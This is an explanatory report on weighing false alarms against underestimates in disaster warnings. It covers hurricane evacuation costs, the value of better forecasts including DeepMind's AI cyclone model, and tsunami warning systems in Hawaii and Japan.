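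The difference between mandatory orders and no order is also uncertain. It is $5.45 per person, with a 95% confidence interval of about −$1 to $12, and is significant only at the 10% level. Stronger winds may explain some of this difference, because mandatory orders go mainly to the places in most danger and willingness to pay rises to $25 per person where winds are strongest.

A more basic problem is that willingness to pay to leave may not measure a cost. Someone who would pay $100 to get away from a hurricane but spends only $60 is $40 better off than if they had been unable to leave. Leaving cost them $60, and the $100 measures how much they value escaping. If petrol and hotels became free, evacuating would cost much less, but people would be just as keen to escape.

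Gellman and colleagues' figure is therefore closer to the perceived harm of staying home during a hurricane than to the cost of evacuating. An evacuation order could raise the figure by persuading people that the danger is greater. That would be a sign that the order was working, so it would be odd to count the increase against it. For a false alarm, the relevant loss is what people spent and gave up on a trip they turned out not to need. The $11 estimate does not measure this loss directly, because it comes only from places that the hurricane reached and where the government declared a disaster.

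When deciding about a particular neighbourhood, household costs are probably a better guide. At $375 per person and the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, leaving is worthwhile if it lowers a person's chance of dying by more than about 1 in 38,000. If the storm has a 24% chance of striking, the average in Regnier's main result, then the risk of death from staying through a strike would have to be at least 1 in 9,000 to justify leaving. The risk is well above that for people on a low island who might drown in a storm surge, but it may not be for people in solid houses 30 miles inland.

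### Losses that last into the following year

Kaplan finds that the economic costs of evacuation last into the second year after the storm, whereas Gellman and colleagues expect them to be purely short-term. Counties under evacuation orders had fewer deaths than similarly affected counties that did not evacuate, but they also had lower personal income, fewer jobs and fewer businesses. These economic losses probably occurred because people from wealthier neighbourhoods were slow to come back.

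Kaplan found that 64% of the orders issued from 2016 to 2022 were justified when considering mortality benefits alone, but only about a quarter were justified after including these lasting economic losses. The benefits of the largest orders still far exceeded their costs.

A few large orders account for so much of the benefit that a typical order could be a mistake, even though evacuation orders as a whole save lives at a reasonable price. But the result depends on comparing counties that were alike. Officials order evacuations where they expect the worst damage, and damage itself keeps people away and closes businesses. Kaplan uses a statistical technique called instrumental variables to try to isolate differences in orders that are unrelated to the damage. If those differences are still partly related to it, the estimated cost of an order includes losses that the storm caused.

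### The evacuation of Houston

Evacuations can also kill people. Hurricane Rita approached Texas in September 2005, less than a month after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. According to an opinion article from the Foundation for Economic Education, 2.5 million people tried to leave Houston and about 130 died in the evacuation, roughly half of them before the storm reached Texas. In the count that Wiens and colleagues quote, most of the deaths came from heat in stationary traffic. A bus carrying nursing-home residents also caught fire near Dallas, killing 23.

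The totals vary because it is hard to decide which deaths the journey caused, especially among people who were already ill. If 130 people died, that is about 1 in 19,000 of those who set out. At $11.2 million per life, the loss is almost $1.5 billion, or about $580 for each person who left. The total loss is nearly three times what Gellman and colleagues estimate for the twelve hurricanes they studied combined.

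Rita turned away from Houston, but most of the people who died on the road would have faced the same heat and traffic if it had not. Such deaths therefore raise the level of risk needed to justify an evacuation order. If Houston had a one in four chance of a direct hit, evacuating would have saved lives on average only if a hit would have killed more than about 520 of the 2.5 million people who left, had they stayed.

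A death toll that high is plausible in the low-lying areas near Galveston Bay, where a storm surge could flood whole neighbourhoods, but less so on the higher ground inland, where many of the evacuees lived. Officials had not ordered all of these inland residents to leave, and their cars blocked the roads for people behind them in real danger.

Planners in the region have since tried to separate the two groups. A transport planner for the Houston-Galveston area told *Planning* (2016) that they start with coastal postal codes and ask everyone else to stay put until those residents are out. Like replacing county-wide tornado warnings with smaller ones, this reduces needless responses without requiring a better forecast. It also shortens the time needed to clear the people who have to go, so officials can wait longer before ordering an evacuation.

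### Whether people leave again

In *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) looked for a cry-wolf effect among coastal residents of the Carolinas after Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, which struck less than two months apart in 1996. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina, so South Carolina residents who prepared or left did so for hurricanes that made landfall elsewhere. Dow and Cutter found that an earlier false alarm had little effect on whether people evacuated the next time.

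This result fits the weak and inconsistent effects in the tornado surveys. But it comes from one region and one pair of storms, and it relies on people's own accounts of why they stayed or left. Two false alarms in one summer may also do less harm than the long series a cautious city would have, based on Regnier's figures.

Houston's experience suggests that a miserable evacuation may put people off more than a needless one. When Hurricane Ike threatened the same area in 2008, more than 140,000 residents failed to evacuate, and Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2023) report that many people who had sat in Rita's traffic jams chose not to leave. Rita was a false alarm for Houston and the evacuation was also terrible, so it is unclear which of the two kept people at home during Ike. But most of the residents in Dow and Cutter's survey were still willing to evacuate after storms had missed them, and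 they had not spent a day stuck in traffic.

If the journey is what people remember, its delays and expense would affect whether they obey the next order. Officials could then protect compliance by keeping traffic moving and hotel bills down, even if they cannot reduce the number of false alarms.

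## What more accurate hurricane forecasts have been worth

Faster roads and smaller evacuation zones reduce needless evacuations even without better forecasts. American hurricane forecasts have also become much more accurate since 2007, and two economists have estimated what that improvement was worth. They have strong evidence on the cost of underestimating a hurricane, but much weaker evidence on the cost of overestimating one.

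### Thirty-one hurricanes, county by county

*The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024; working paper revised February 2026) covers the 31 hurricanes that made landfall in the continental United States from 2005 to 2022. These storms caused over 70% of the direct property damage and about 40% of the deaths from all environmental hazards in the country during those years.

A hurricane's category describes its strongest winds over the sea, which are a poor guide to the wind in a county further inland. Molina and Rudik therefore rebuilt the forecast for every county from the path and strength that the National Hurricane Center (NHC) predicted for each storm. The NHC turns its prediction into probabilities by adding errors like those it made over the previous five years, which gives 1,000 possible versions of the storm. Molina and Rudik used a wind model to calculate the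 wind in each county in all 1,000 versions. The average is the county's forecast, and the standard deviation measures the forecast's uncertainty. They combined the forecasts made one, two and three days before landfall. They then used the same wind model to calculate the actual winds from the storm's recorded path and strength.

They compared these forecasts with county records of damage and deaths, and with spending by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They counted each death as a loss of $9.39 million and left out injuries because the records don't show their severity.

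Forecasts can save money only if someone acts on them, and FEMA does so by funding protective measures. Counties with forecast winds above 30 metres per second (m/s), or 67 miles per hour, received about $36 million more for these measures than counties with forecast winds below 5 m/s. Counties with forecast winds of 20 to 25 m/s received only about $4 million more. The money pays for evacuations, police overtime, temporary levees and generators.

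### The cost of an underestimate

Molina and Rudik then compared counties that had the same actual wind and rain but different forecast errors. Where the forecast wind speed was 8 to 10 m/s too low, damage was about $220 million higher per county than with an accurate forecast, and FEMA spent about $20 million more on recovery. An error of that size can put a hurricane one or two categories too low, but it occurred in only about 1.7% of cases. Errors half as large were more common and added about $47 million in damage, so damage rises much faster than the error.

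In their appendix, Molina and Rudik estimate that underestimating wind speed by one more metre per second costs a county with hurricane-force winds about $69 million. They find no significant cost in other counties.

The comparison is between counties with equal winds, so the extra damage presumably comes from precautions people didn't take. But $220 million is about $5,600 per person in a typical affected county, which is a lot to save by boarding up windows, filling sandbags and moving cars. Molina and Rudik acknowledge that researchers know little about how well particular precautions work.

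The worst underestimates might also come from storms that are unusually destructive for their wind speed. Hurricane Katrina strengthened more than expected just before landfall, and its storm surge may have done damage that a county's average wind doesn't reflect. Molina and Rudik tested for this by comparing only counties that were more closely alike, including in whether they were on the coast and which side of the storm they were on. The results hardly changed, which makes this explanation less likely, but they had no data on the surge itself.

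The damage records are also rough. They list losses by month, and four pairs of hurricanes that struck in the same month have identical totals. Gustav and Ike, for instance, are each listed at $21.26 billion for September 2008. If each storm was given the whole month's damage, the $377 billion total for all 31 hurricanes includes about $40 billion twice. Such errors are probably more likely to hide a link between forecasts and damage than to create a false one, but they make the average hurricane look costlier than it was.

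### Valuing precautions that nobody recorded

A better forecast should also save money when a storm turns out weaker than feared, because people will have spent less on plywood and hotels. Nobody keeps records of most of this spending, so Molina and Rudik assume that people choose the level of precaution that minimises the average combined cost of precautions and damage.

At the level of precautions that minimizes total expected cost, spending one more dollar would reduce expected damage by exactly one dollar. If a slightly better forecast leads people to prepare slightly more or less, the change in their spending and the resulting change in damage cancel out, a result economists call the envelope theorem. The only remaining benefit of the better forecast is that large errors become rarer, and the value of that benefit depends only on the damage.

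A simple case shows why the squared error matters. Let e be the forecast error, and suppose that once people have prepared, damage is

D = d₀ + d₁e + βe².

If errors average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, the middle term averages zero and e² averages σ². Average damage is then d₀ + βσ², so a small reduction in σ saves

2σβ

for each unit of the reduction. Molina and Rudik prove that the same formula holds for other damage curves, as long as the errors follow a bell curve. They estimate β by regressing damage plus recovery spending on the squared error, while holding the actual wind and rain constant.

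For counties with hurricane-force winds, β is about $5.5 million. The average σ is 1.4 m/s, so the formula gives savings of 2 × 1.4 × 5.5, or about $15 million per county for each metre per second of reduction in σ. Forecasts improved by about 0.046 m/s a year, so each year of progress saves such a county roughly $700,000 per hurricane.

In 2007, after two disastrous hurricane seasons, NOAA began a program to improve its hurricane forecasts. Errors in predicted wind speed, which had been falling by about 0.4% a year, have since fallen by about 3% a year. Molina and Rudik calculated how uncertain the forecasts for the 26 later hurricanes would have been at the old rate of progress, and used β to value the difference. They conclude that the faster improvement reduced total hurricane costs by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane. The program's budget from 2009 to 2019 was about $250 million,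 an eighth of the estimated saving from an average hurricane.

### How much of the $2 billion is observed

In the records, damage was higher after underestimates. The $2 billion saving is inferred from that difference, using the assumption about precautions and a guess at how forecasts would have developed without the faster progress after 2007. The calculation also applies a formula for small improvements to a large one. With much worse forecasts, people might have protected themselves in other ways, such as preparing more heavily for every storm, so the true saving could be smaller.

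Molina and Rudik did not measure the cost of over-forecasting separately. In their data, storms cause slightly less damage when forecasts overestimate them, because people prepare more than they need to. Molina and Rudik still warn against exaggerating forecasts to reduce damage, since exaggeration leads to costly precautions they did not measure and may erode trust. The $2 billion includes savings on needless precautions, which they inferred from theory.

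About 18% of FEMA's protective spending went to counties where the wind stayed below 20 m/s, and Molina and Rudik suggest that, in hindsight, this money may have been misallocated. It comes to about $1.4 billion for all 31 hurricanes, or $46 million each. Some of those counties may have flooded, in which case the money was not wasted. The figure also excludes spending by households and businesses.

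The formula's assumption that people prepare to the ideal extent is hard to accept for evacuations, because the official who orders one bears little of its cost. Molina and Rudik found that FEMA spends more on protection when a forecast is more certain. If officials already order too much protection, part of that extra spending is waste and the formula overstates the value of accuracy. The formula understates that value if people prepare too little because insurers will pay for the damage.

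Deaths also rise after underestimates, but Molina and Rudik report that the result comes mainly from property losses. The study is therefore better evidence about protecting buildings than about evacuating people. Leaving out Hurricane Katrina lowers the estimate and leaving out Hurricane Michael raises it, but no single storm accounts for it.

Surveys give a much lower value. Molina and Rudik cite studies in which households in hurricane-prone areas valued recent improvements at a total of about $300 million a year. The estimate of $2 billion per hurricane comes to more than $3 billion a year. Households may not count losses that insurers and governments pay for, and many may not know that forecasts have improved.

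### Better tracks and needless evacuations

The predicted path matters at least as much as the wind speed for evacuations. Molina and Rudik's estimates of the value of better track forecasts are mostly small and imprecise, whether or not they hold wind and rain constant. But these estimates are based only on damage and recovery spending, and Molina and Rudik could not count people who left a city that the storm then missed.

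A rough calculation suggests that such false alarms should have become much less common. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the NHC's average two-day track error for Atlantic storms in 2025 as 53 nautical miles. If errors are equally likely in every direction, that corresponds to a forecast circle with a radius of about 63 nautical miles. In 2007, the two-day circle had a radius of 124 nautical miles, and even the one-day circle had a radius of 69.

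Kim and Bickel's method then gives these chances of a strike two days ahead:

| Forecast | City at the predicted landfall point | City 150 nautical miles along the coast |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 31% | 16% |
| 2025 | 57% | 6% |

An official who evacuates a city when the chance of a strike reaches 10% would have evacuated both cities in 2007 but only one in 2025. That evacuation would also have been much more likely to prove necessary. The direction of the change is clear, although the figures come from a single season and the method simplifies how storms behave.

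Lowe, Evans and Young (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Hurricane Evacuation Casualties and Costs in Florida*, simulated more than 400,000 evacuations of the Florida coast, varying the accuracy of the forecast, the lead time and how far the evacuation extended beyond the forecast cone. More accurate track forecasts reduced the average total cost, but could increase casualties if officials responded by evacuating too short a stretch of coast.

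This can happen because the cone shows only where the storm's centre is likely to go. As forecasts improve, the cone gets narrower but the storm does not. Suppose a hurricane endangers 100 kilometres of coast on each side of its centre, and landfall errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation equal to half the cone's width. Suppose also that officials evacuate the coast inside the cone, with or without a margin on each side.

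| Half-width of cone | Margin on each side | Coast evacuated | Average share of endangered coast left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 km | none | 400 km | 34% |
| 100 km | none | 200 km | 39% |
| 200 km | 250 km | 900 km | 3% |
| 100 km | 250 km | 700 km | 0.2% |

Without a margin, halving the forecast error halves the evacuation but leaves slightly more of the endangered coast without an order. With a fixed margin of 250 kilometres, the better forecast reduces both needless evacuations and misses.

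In a simulation, Lowe and colleagues found that about 250 kilometres on each side was the best margin, since going further hardly reduced casualties. That result depends on the price they put on a casualty, and a 250-kilometre margin means many people will leave unnecessarily. Ordering evacuations earlier, instead of waiting for a better forecast, reduced casualties because more of the affected households left, and it raised the combined cost of evacuations and casualties by a few percent at most.

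### How an AI model forecasts a hurricane

Since 2025, the largest improvements in track forecasts have come from artificial intelligence. Conventional models predict the weather by solving the equations that govern the atmosphere. The two main types used for hurricanes are global models, which capture the large air currents that steer a storm, and regional models, which have the finer detail needed to predict its strength.

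Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a single model, WeatherNext Cyclones, that predicts both. Google trained the model, a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples), on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. The model starts from the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state a short time later, and then predicts onward from that result, up to 15 days ahead. As it does this, it also predicts each storm's position, strength and extent of strong winds.

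The model produces an ensemble of forecasts, 50 at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. The larger ensemble is useful for dangers that justify evacuating even when they are unlikely. If a disastrous scenario has a 1% chance of happening, a set of 50 forecasts has about a 60% chance of missing it entirely, while about ten in a set of 1,000 will include it.

The model's grid points are 28 kilometres apart, much farther apart than in the regional models that forecasters rely on to predict a storm's strength. Google DeepMind says it is still an open question why the model predicts strength so well at this resolution.

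### The extra day of warning

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that for storms from 2023 to 2025, Google's model had an average advantage of a day or more over leading operational models, so its three-day forecast was about as accurate as their two-day forecast. Most of these researchers work for Google, though some are NHC forecasters. An outside comparison supports the result for tracks. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau and Renard, 2026) found that Google's model predicted locations better than the main European physics-based ensemble for 90% of the storms they evaluated in 2025.

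The extra day is an advantage over other computer models. The public, however, gets the NHC's official forecast, which combines several models with the judgement of experienced forecasters. The advantage over that forecast is smaller and depends on the ocean and the lead time.

| Season | NHC's average track error | DeepMind's model compared with the NHC |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2025 | 20 nautical miles at 12 hours, 162 at five days | Slightly better from 12 to 72 hours |
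| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | 19 nautical miles at 12 hours, 100 at five days | Better from two to five days |

The gap seems to have widened in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September the model's five-day errors across the Atlantic and Pacific were as much as 30% lower than the NHC's. If the NHC's errors grew with lead time as they did in the Atlantic in 2025, that reduction would make a five-day forecast about as accurate as a four-day one.

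Officials usually decide on evacuations two or three days before a hurricane arrives. At that range, the model's forecasts were only slightly better than the NHC's in the Atlantic in 2025. But the NHC began using AI models that season, so its own forecasts already benefited somewhat from AI, and this comparison understates how much AI has improved forecasts.

An extra day of accuracy could reduce either error. Officials could order an evacuation a day earlier on equally good evidence, giving crowded cities and people who move slowly more time, or they could order it at the usual time and evacuate fewer places. Regnier found that shortening the lead time by six hours can cut the false alarm rate by more than 10% in some regions. If an extra day of accuracy had the same effect as four such reductions, the rate would fall by about a third. That is probably too optimistic for the Atlantic, because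 the model is only slightly more accurate than the NHC at those ranges.

### Strength, spread and sudden changes

AI has improved predictions of a storm's strength less than predictions of its path. In the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's model was about as good as the NHC at most lead times, and Lowry reports that it was again matching the NHC in 2026. The European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks well in 2025 but, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), had essentially no skill at predicting strength. Its developers introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the error by two-thirds in tests on 2025 storms, though so far only for single forecasts, not the ensemble.

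Molina and Rudik's $2 billion figure therefore can't be applied to AI forecasts by assuming that a better track forecast is worth as much as a better wind forecast. The main benefit of better track forecasts is probably fewer needless evacuations, whose cost their study did not measure.

Some ensembles also vary too little. WeatherNext 3, a newer Google model, predicts track and strength slightly more accurately than its predecessor, but its forecasts of strength and wind extent tend to be more tightly bunched than they should be (*WeatherNext 3*, 2026). This matters most to people who act on small probabilities. Suppose an ensemble predicts winds of 80 knots with a standard deviation of 10 knots, when the standard deviation should be 15 knots. It will show a 2% chance of winds above 100 knots, although the real chance is 9%. A town that evacuates at 5% would stay when it should leave, even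 if the central forecast were as accurate as possible.

Computer forecasts can also change sharply every 6 or 12 hours. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much lower track errors than any competitor, but Lowry notes that its early forecasts shifted far more than the official one. NHC forecasters deliberately adjust their predictions gradually, at some loss of accuracy, because a city can't easily reverse an evacuation when the next forecast moves the storm away. If officials followed each new run of the most accurate model, they might order more needless evacuations than if they followed a slightly less accurate but steadier forecast.

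Forecasters did combine the two successfully for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. NOAA reports that four days before landfall the NHC predicted a major hurricane over western Jamaica, with a track error of 11 nautical miles. Google DeepMind's model predicted the track about as well as the official forecast or slightly better, and much better than the other individual models. DeepMind says its model helped the NHC predict the landfall and the storm's rapid strengthening, which gave emergency teams time to prepare.

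### Hurricane Isaias and the orders to leave

Hurricane Isaias came ashore at Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, as a category 2 storm on 9 October 2026. The conventional models had favoured a slower storm that would land further west, near Louisiana or Mississippi. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that the main European and American physics-based ensembles predicted landfall at least 24 hours too late. DeepMind's model came closest to the right place and, three days ahead, was within a few hours of the right time. It was less accurate on the storm's strength, which the National Hurricane Center's blended forecast predicted better, the center's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

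If officials had relied only on the conventional models, they could have made both errors at once. People in Louisiana might have evacuated unnecessarily, while people in the Panhandle thought they had another day to leave.

That does not show that the AI forecast changed any evacuation order. *Officials have ordered evacuations along the Gulf coast in seven counties* (Wood, 2026) reported on 8 October, the day before landfall, that evacuations had already begun in low-lying areas of Florida. *Hurricane Isaias prompts evacuation orders for Florida, Alabama counties* (ABC News, 2026) lists the seven counties, including Okaloosa, where Destin is. In Alabama, the governor ordered visitors to leave Baldwin County and Dauphin Island. ABC News does not link any of these orders to the AI model, and Meszaros, who describes how forecasters used the model, does not mention evacuation orders.

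The timing doesn't show whether the AI forecast affected the evacuation orders either. DeepMind's model had placed the landfall accurately about two days before Wood's report, but by that Thursday the storm was close enough that officials might have chosen the same counties without it. The NHC also blends several models, so the early AI track could have influenced the orders through the official forecast without any governor or county official knowing. To find out, researchers would need to reconstruct what the NHC would have predicted without AI, then ask officials whom they would have told to leave, and when.

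## Tsunami warnings in the Pacific: needless evacuations and underestimated waves

A tsunami is a series of long waves that usually starts when an undersea earthquake moves the sea floor. It may reach land within minutes or take most of a day. For most of the twentieth century, warning centres could detect the earthquake quickly but had no good way to measure the wave in the open ocean, so they had to guess its height. Forecasts erred in both directions. Hawaii repeatedly evacuated its coast for waves that flooded nothing, and in 2011 Japan forecast a three-metre tsunami for coasts where the water reached at least eight metres.

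### Why an earthquake is a poor guide to the wave

Seismic waves travel more than ten times as fast as a tsunami, so a seismometer in Honolulu registers an earthquake off Alaska or Chile hours before the tsunami arrives. The United States opened its first tsunami warning centre there in 1949, after a tsunami from Alaska devastated parts of Hawaii in 1946. Its staff could predict when a wave would arrive, because a tsunami's speed depends on the depth of the water, but they had to infer its height from the size of the earthquake.

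An earthquake's magnitude is an unreliable guide to the size of its tsunami. *Evolution of tsunami warning systems and products* (Bernard and Titov, 2015) puts the share of an earthquake's energy that goes into the tsunami at around 0.1%, and earthquakes of the same magnitude can produce very different waves. In 1896, people on Japan's Sanriku coast felt only weak shaking before a tsunami that reached heights of 38 metres and killed 22,000. In 1933, violent shaking on the same coast sent many people to high ground before another giant tsunami, which killed about 3,000.

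About a fifth of tsunamis come from landslides, eruptions and other causes. When a volcano erupted in Tonga in 2022, warning centres that relied on earthquake data struggled to judge the threat and issued confusing, late information, according to Bernard, Meinig and colleagues in *50 Years of PMEL Tsunami Research and Development*.

Tide gauges measure the water level directly, but the shape of the harbour and the nearby sea floor distort the wave, so a reading from one port is a poor guide to the wave's height at another.

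Officials who knew little more than the size of an earthquake usually chose to evacuate. Bernard and Titov report that 75% of the resulting alarms were false, meaning that people evacuated and the tsunami flooded nothing. The false alarm ratio for American tornado warnings is about the same, but the tsunami figure is based on only about 20 warnings, and each false tsunami alarm costs far more.

### What false alarms cost Hawaii

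Cox (1977) estimated that each false alarm cost Hawaii $777,000. In *Community disruptions and business costs for distant tsunami evacuations*, Wood, Wilson and colleagues (2016) convert this to about $3.0 million in 2016 dollars. The estimate assumes a three-hour evacuation on a normal workday and includes losses to hotels, shops and the waterfront as well as public spending.

Cox also estimated the cost of the cry-wolf effect, counting deaths and injuries in later tsunamis among people who had lost confidence in the warnings. This came to $42,000 a year, compared with $264,000 a year for the responses themselves. By these estimates, lost trust accounts for only about a seventh of the combined cost, but the result depends on an assumption about how many people would stay behind the next time.

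The best-known false alarm came in May 1986, after an earthquake in the Aleutian Islands. Officials evacuated Waikīkī, the state sent all its employees home and schools released their pupils, which jammed the main roads. The tsunami arrived when expected but caused no flooding. The state put the cost at about $41 million, which Bernard and colleagues convert to $112 million in recent dollars.

Even after adjusting for inflation, that is nearly 30 times Cox's figure. The 1986 evacuation was more disruptive than the one Cox assumed, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap, and other estimates don't resolve it. Wood and colleagues cite $88.2 million in 2016 dollars for a warning in 1996, while a researcher told the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999) that a false warning cost the state about $30 million. After an evacuation in 2010, Hawaii's counties spent only about $763,000 on overtime and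 other expenses (Tsai, 2010, *Tsunami costs $763,000*). If the larger totals are right, nearly all of the cost must be lost work and business.

Whether evacuating so often made sense depends on the cost estimate. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, a $112 million evacuation has to save about 8 people to justify its cost. If only one evacuation in four is followed by flooding, that one has to save about 32 people to justify all four. According to the National Weather Service, nine tsunamis have killed 294 people in Hawaii, an average of about 33 each, so the old policy would have roughly broken even. At Cox's much lower estimate, saving one person in each flood would be enough. The case for evacuating is stronger now because far more people live and stay on Hawaii's coasts than in 1946, although no evacuation saves everyone.

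If the 1986 tsunami had been destructive, the evacuation might not have saved many people. Thousands were still in the danger zone when the first waves were due, many of them stuck in their cars, and the tsunami expert Gerard Fryer said that a destructive wave could have killed dozens (Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Isle response hard to predict*, 2004). The warning centre did not accept that it had made a mistake. One of its scientists told reporters the next day that the danger had been real and that Hawaii had been lucky (account republished by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser).

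### Measuring the wave in deep water

The anger over 1986 led NOAA to begin research the following year on measuring tsunamis at sea. This produced DART (Deep-ocean Assessment and Reporting of Tsunamis), a pressure recorder on the sea floor linked to a buoy. A passing tsunami raises the water level above the recorder, which increases the pressure. The recorder can detect a change in water level of half a centimetre, or one part in a million in water 5,000 metres deep. Wind waves hardly affect it, because their pressure fades with depth. The recorder sends its readings by sound to the buoy, which relays them by satellite to the warning centres.

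Forecasters begin with a simulation based on the earthquake. After the wave passes a sensor, they adjust the simulated source until the model matches the measurement, then use the model to predict flooding on distant coasts. In tests on eight tsunamis, the forecasts were within about 20% of coastal gauge readings.

The sensors had their first real test in November 2003, when NOAA had six in place. A magnitude 7.5 earthquake off the Aleutians produced a tsunami due in Hawaii at 1:35 a.m. If the warning centres had judged it dangerous, the state would have sounded its sirens and evacuated every coast. The sensor data indicated a small tsunami, and the wave that reached Hilo measured about 30 centimetres from crest to trough.

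Eddie Bernard, who had spent years developing the system, estimated that avoiding this evacuation saved Hawaii $60 million to $70 million in a single night, several times the roughly $10 million it had cost to develop and install the sensors (Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Tsunami detectors work as advertised*, 2004). Cox had calculated that research able to cut false-alarm costs by 80% would be worth $307,000 a year for ten years, which is also a total of about $10 million in 2004 dollars.

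Hawaii might have avoided the evacuation even without the sensors. Charles McCreery, the director of the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, said the new data had confirmed "the way we were leaning already" based on coastal gauges.

NOAA's *Tsunamis* credits better forecasts with avoiding at least three unnecessary evacuations of Hawaii, saving an estimated $200 million in 2011 dollars. The figure comes from a paper by Bernard and Christian Meinig, who both helped develop the system, and it depends on the high estimates of the cost of an evacuation.

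Hawaii has evacuated at least three times since 2003. In February 2010, as many as 100,000 people left after an earthquake in Chile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tsunami watch* (2010). Waves of more than five feet did little damage, and the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that predicted heights in some areas were off by up to 50%. In March 2011, forecasters used four sensors near Japan to predict flooding in Hawaii six hours ahead. The sea flooded parts of every island, and nobody died. The third evacuation, in July 2025, was for a modest wave, as in 2010.

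Two of these three evacuations therefore look largely unnecessary, so they don't show that the false alarm ratio has fallen. The number of false alarms has probably fallen, though, if NOAA is right about the evacuations that were avoided. A proper test would take every earthquake since 2003 that would have triggered a warning under the old rules and count how many led to an evacuation.

The sensors also can't measure a tsunami until it reaches them. In 2011, forecasters could make a good estimate of the wave's energy from a single sensor 56 minutes after the earthquake. That left Hawaii hours to prepare, but by then the tsunami had reached parts of Japan.

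### Japan's forecasts on 11 March 2011

Tsunamis can strike Japan within minutes of an earthquake, so the Japan Meteorological Agency issues its first warning after about three minutes. It calculates the earthquake's location and magnitude, then looks up the closest match in a database of simulated tsunamis. The agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) gives the sequence of forecasts after the earthquake at 14:46 on 11 March 2011.

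| Time of forecast | Main evidence | Miyagi | Iwate | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:50 | Seismometers, magnitude 7.9 | 6 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| 15:14 | GPS buoy 10 km offshore | over 10 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| 15:31 | GPS buoys and coastal gauges | over 10 m | over 10 m | over 10 m |

Gauges in the three prefectures recorded heights of at least 8 to 9.3 metres before the waves damaged them or cut off their data. Marks on land at Ofunato, in Iwate, indicated heights of up to 16 metres. About 20,000 people died or went missing.

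The first forecasts were too low because the quick method of calculating magnitude uses seismic waves with periods of up to about five seconds. As earthquakes get very large, slower waves keep growing but these short ones stay about the same size, so the method cannot distinguish a magnitude 9 from an 8. The true magnitude was 9.0, so the earthquake released about 45 times as much energy as the first estimate of 7.9 implied. That estimate looked right to the forecasters on duty because researchers had expected a magnitude 7 to 8 earthquake in that area.

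A more reliable calculation of the magnitude should have been ready after about 15 minutes, but the shaking was too strong for most of the seismometers it relied on. By the time the agency obtained a magnitude of 8.8, after about 50 minutes, it had already raised its forecasts twice using measurements of the water. It also had access to seafloor pressure gauges further out than the GPS buoys, but had no procedure yet for using them to update warnings.

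The warning would count as a hit in a simple tally of hits and misses, because it went out to the right coasts within three minutes. But a three-metre forecast gave people behind a five-metre seawall in Iwate a reason to stay. In its review, the agency accepts that the low figures may have led people to think the walls would hold and may have delayed their escape. Cyranoski reports in *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates* that the agency's head of earthquake and tsunami observations said outright that the forecast "led to a slow evacuation". Bernard and Titov add that many of the later updates never reached the people in danger. None of these accounts estimates how many died as a result.

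The agency also announced the first small waves as they arrived, including one of 0.2 metres, and these reports may have persuaded some people to delay or stop evacuating. People in Hilo had made a similar mistake in 1960, when they went back to the shore after two small waves. The third was large, and the tsunami killed 61 people there.

An earlier false alarm may also have contributed. In February 2010, Japan ordered 400,000 people to leave the coast because of the tsunami from Chile, but the largest wave was about four feet. Some people may have remembered that a year later, though the agency does not list it among the problems it found.

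### The new rules

Since March 2013, when an earthquake may be larger than first estimated, the agency has based its first warning on the largest earthquake considered possible in the area. The warning describes the expected wave as "huge" or "high" instead of giving a height, and can compare it with the 2011 disaster. A forecast in metres follows after about 15 minutes.

When the agency does give heights, it uses five classes instead of eight and announces the top of each class, so a forecast of one to three metres becomes "3 m". While a warning is in force, it also withholds small measurements and says only that it is observing a tsunami.

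These rules lower the threshold for a serious warning. The agency also improved detection by installing 80 seismometers that can record very strong shaking and three DART buoys off the Tohoku coast. It adopted quicker checks for underestimated earthquakes, one of which would have put the 2011 earthquake at magnitude 8.8 within 140 seconds. Japan has since invested in a much denser network of 164 pressure sensors on about 1,000 kilometres of undersea cable, at an estimated initial cost of $500 million.

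Assuming the worst for 15 minutes is easy to justify, because people close to the earthquake have no time to wait for a better estimate, and an unnecessary climb up a hill does them little harm. Withholding small measurements for hours is harder to justify. The policy might have saved lives in 2011, but in a false alarm it deprives people of evidence they could use to judge the danger themselves.

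### The Kamchatka earthquake of July 2025

A magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula on 30 July 2025, Japanese time, tested how far warnings for distant coasts had improved. Near the source, the tsunami splashed up to 19 metres above sea level, according to the National Weather Service's *29 July 2025, Mw 8.8, Kamchatka Peninsula, Russia Tsunami*. The waves were much smaller in the places that ordered the largest evacuations.

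Japan issued an advisory 13 minutes after the earthquake, based on a magnitude of 8.0, and raised it to a warning about an hour later, when the estimate had reached 8.7. By late afternoon, 229 municipalities had told 2.01 million people to evacuate (Tuoi Tre News' *Tsunami advisory partially lifted in Japan*). The highest wave was 1.4 metres, at Kuji in Iwate. Japan downgraded its last warnings to advisories after about 12 hours and lifted the last advisory after 32 hours, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's account of the earthquake (2025).

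The wave at Kuji was between 1 and 3 metres high, the range that justifies a warning, although the public forecast for that range is 3 metres. In the city of Shingu, about 2,800 kilometres from the earthquake, the wave reached only about half a metre, so the same warning was a false alarm there.

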